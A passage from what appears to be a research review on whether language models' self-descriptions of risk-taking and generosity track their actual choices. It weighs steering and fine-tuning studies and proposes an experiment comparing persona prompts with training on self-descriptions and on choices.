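Steering experiments support the part about prompts. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, 2026) steered four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters while the models answered questionnaires and played two games of risk. One game used cards, and in the other, pumping up a balloon earned points until it burst. The researchers derived some steering directions from descriptions of risk-taking people and others from the model's own choices in a game. The table shows how often each kind had a clearly larger effect than random directions.

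| Source of the direction | Changed self-reports | Changed risk-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of people | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 tests |

The first row fits the hypothesis, since a description changed what the models said about risk but not what they did. The second row counts against it, because if choices and self-descriptions shared a cause, changing the choices should have changed the descriptions too. Kocielnik and colleagues could also combine two directions to make a model report more caution while taking more risk, or the reverse. They conclude that the link is very weak in these models and suggest that training might strengthen it.

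The second row may also reflect how narrow those directions were. A direction from one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it probably captured something about that game rather than a general taste for risk. Steering directions that are trained, rather than extracted from existing activations, have given different results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Wang and others in which a model learned risky choices through a single trained direction and could still report its taste for risk. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes the result more cautiously, saying that this happens "sometimes". Training may find a direction that covers many kinds of risky choice, and such a direction would be more likely to affect self-description too.

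*Strangers to Themselves* gives a reason to doubt that trained behavior carries over to self-description. Released models predict their own behavior poorly, even though it came from training. When they saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behavior at 0.24, and their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behavior improved some predictions, but it also changed the behavior, so the model was partly describing its earlier behavior.

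However, *Strangers to Themselves* tested whether a model can predict in which situations it will misbehave more, while the risk experiments tested whether it can detect one large shift that a single word can describe. Released models have also had much more training in how to talk about themselves, so their stock self-descriptions may be harder to change.

The hypothesis also draws too sharp a line between prompting and training. Persona prompts change behavior when they almost state which move to make, as in many of the cooperation games. Training on questionnaire answers changed moral choices in the dark-trait experiments, even though the training data contained only descriptions. If that result holds up, the important difference may be whether the weights change, not whether the training data consists of choices.

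A direct test would use three copies of one large model. One would receive a generous persona in its prompt, one would train on generous self-descriptions, and one would train on generous splits of money that never mention character. Each would then divide money in a new kind of game and, in a separate conversation, answer questions about its generosity. The hypothesis predicts that the prompt would mostly change the answers, while training on splits would change both the answers and the divisions. If training on self-descriptions also changed both, the kind of training data would matter less than the hypothesis assumes. Researchers would need to repeat the measurements throughout training, because Qwen3 32B's self-reports became accurate long after its choices changed.
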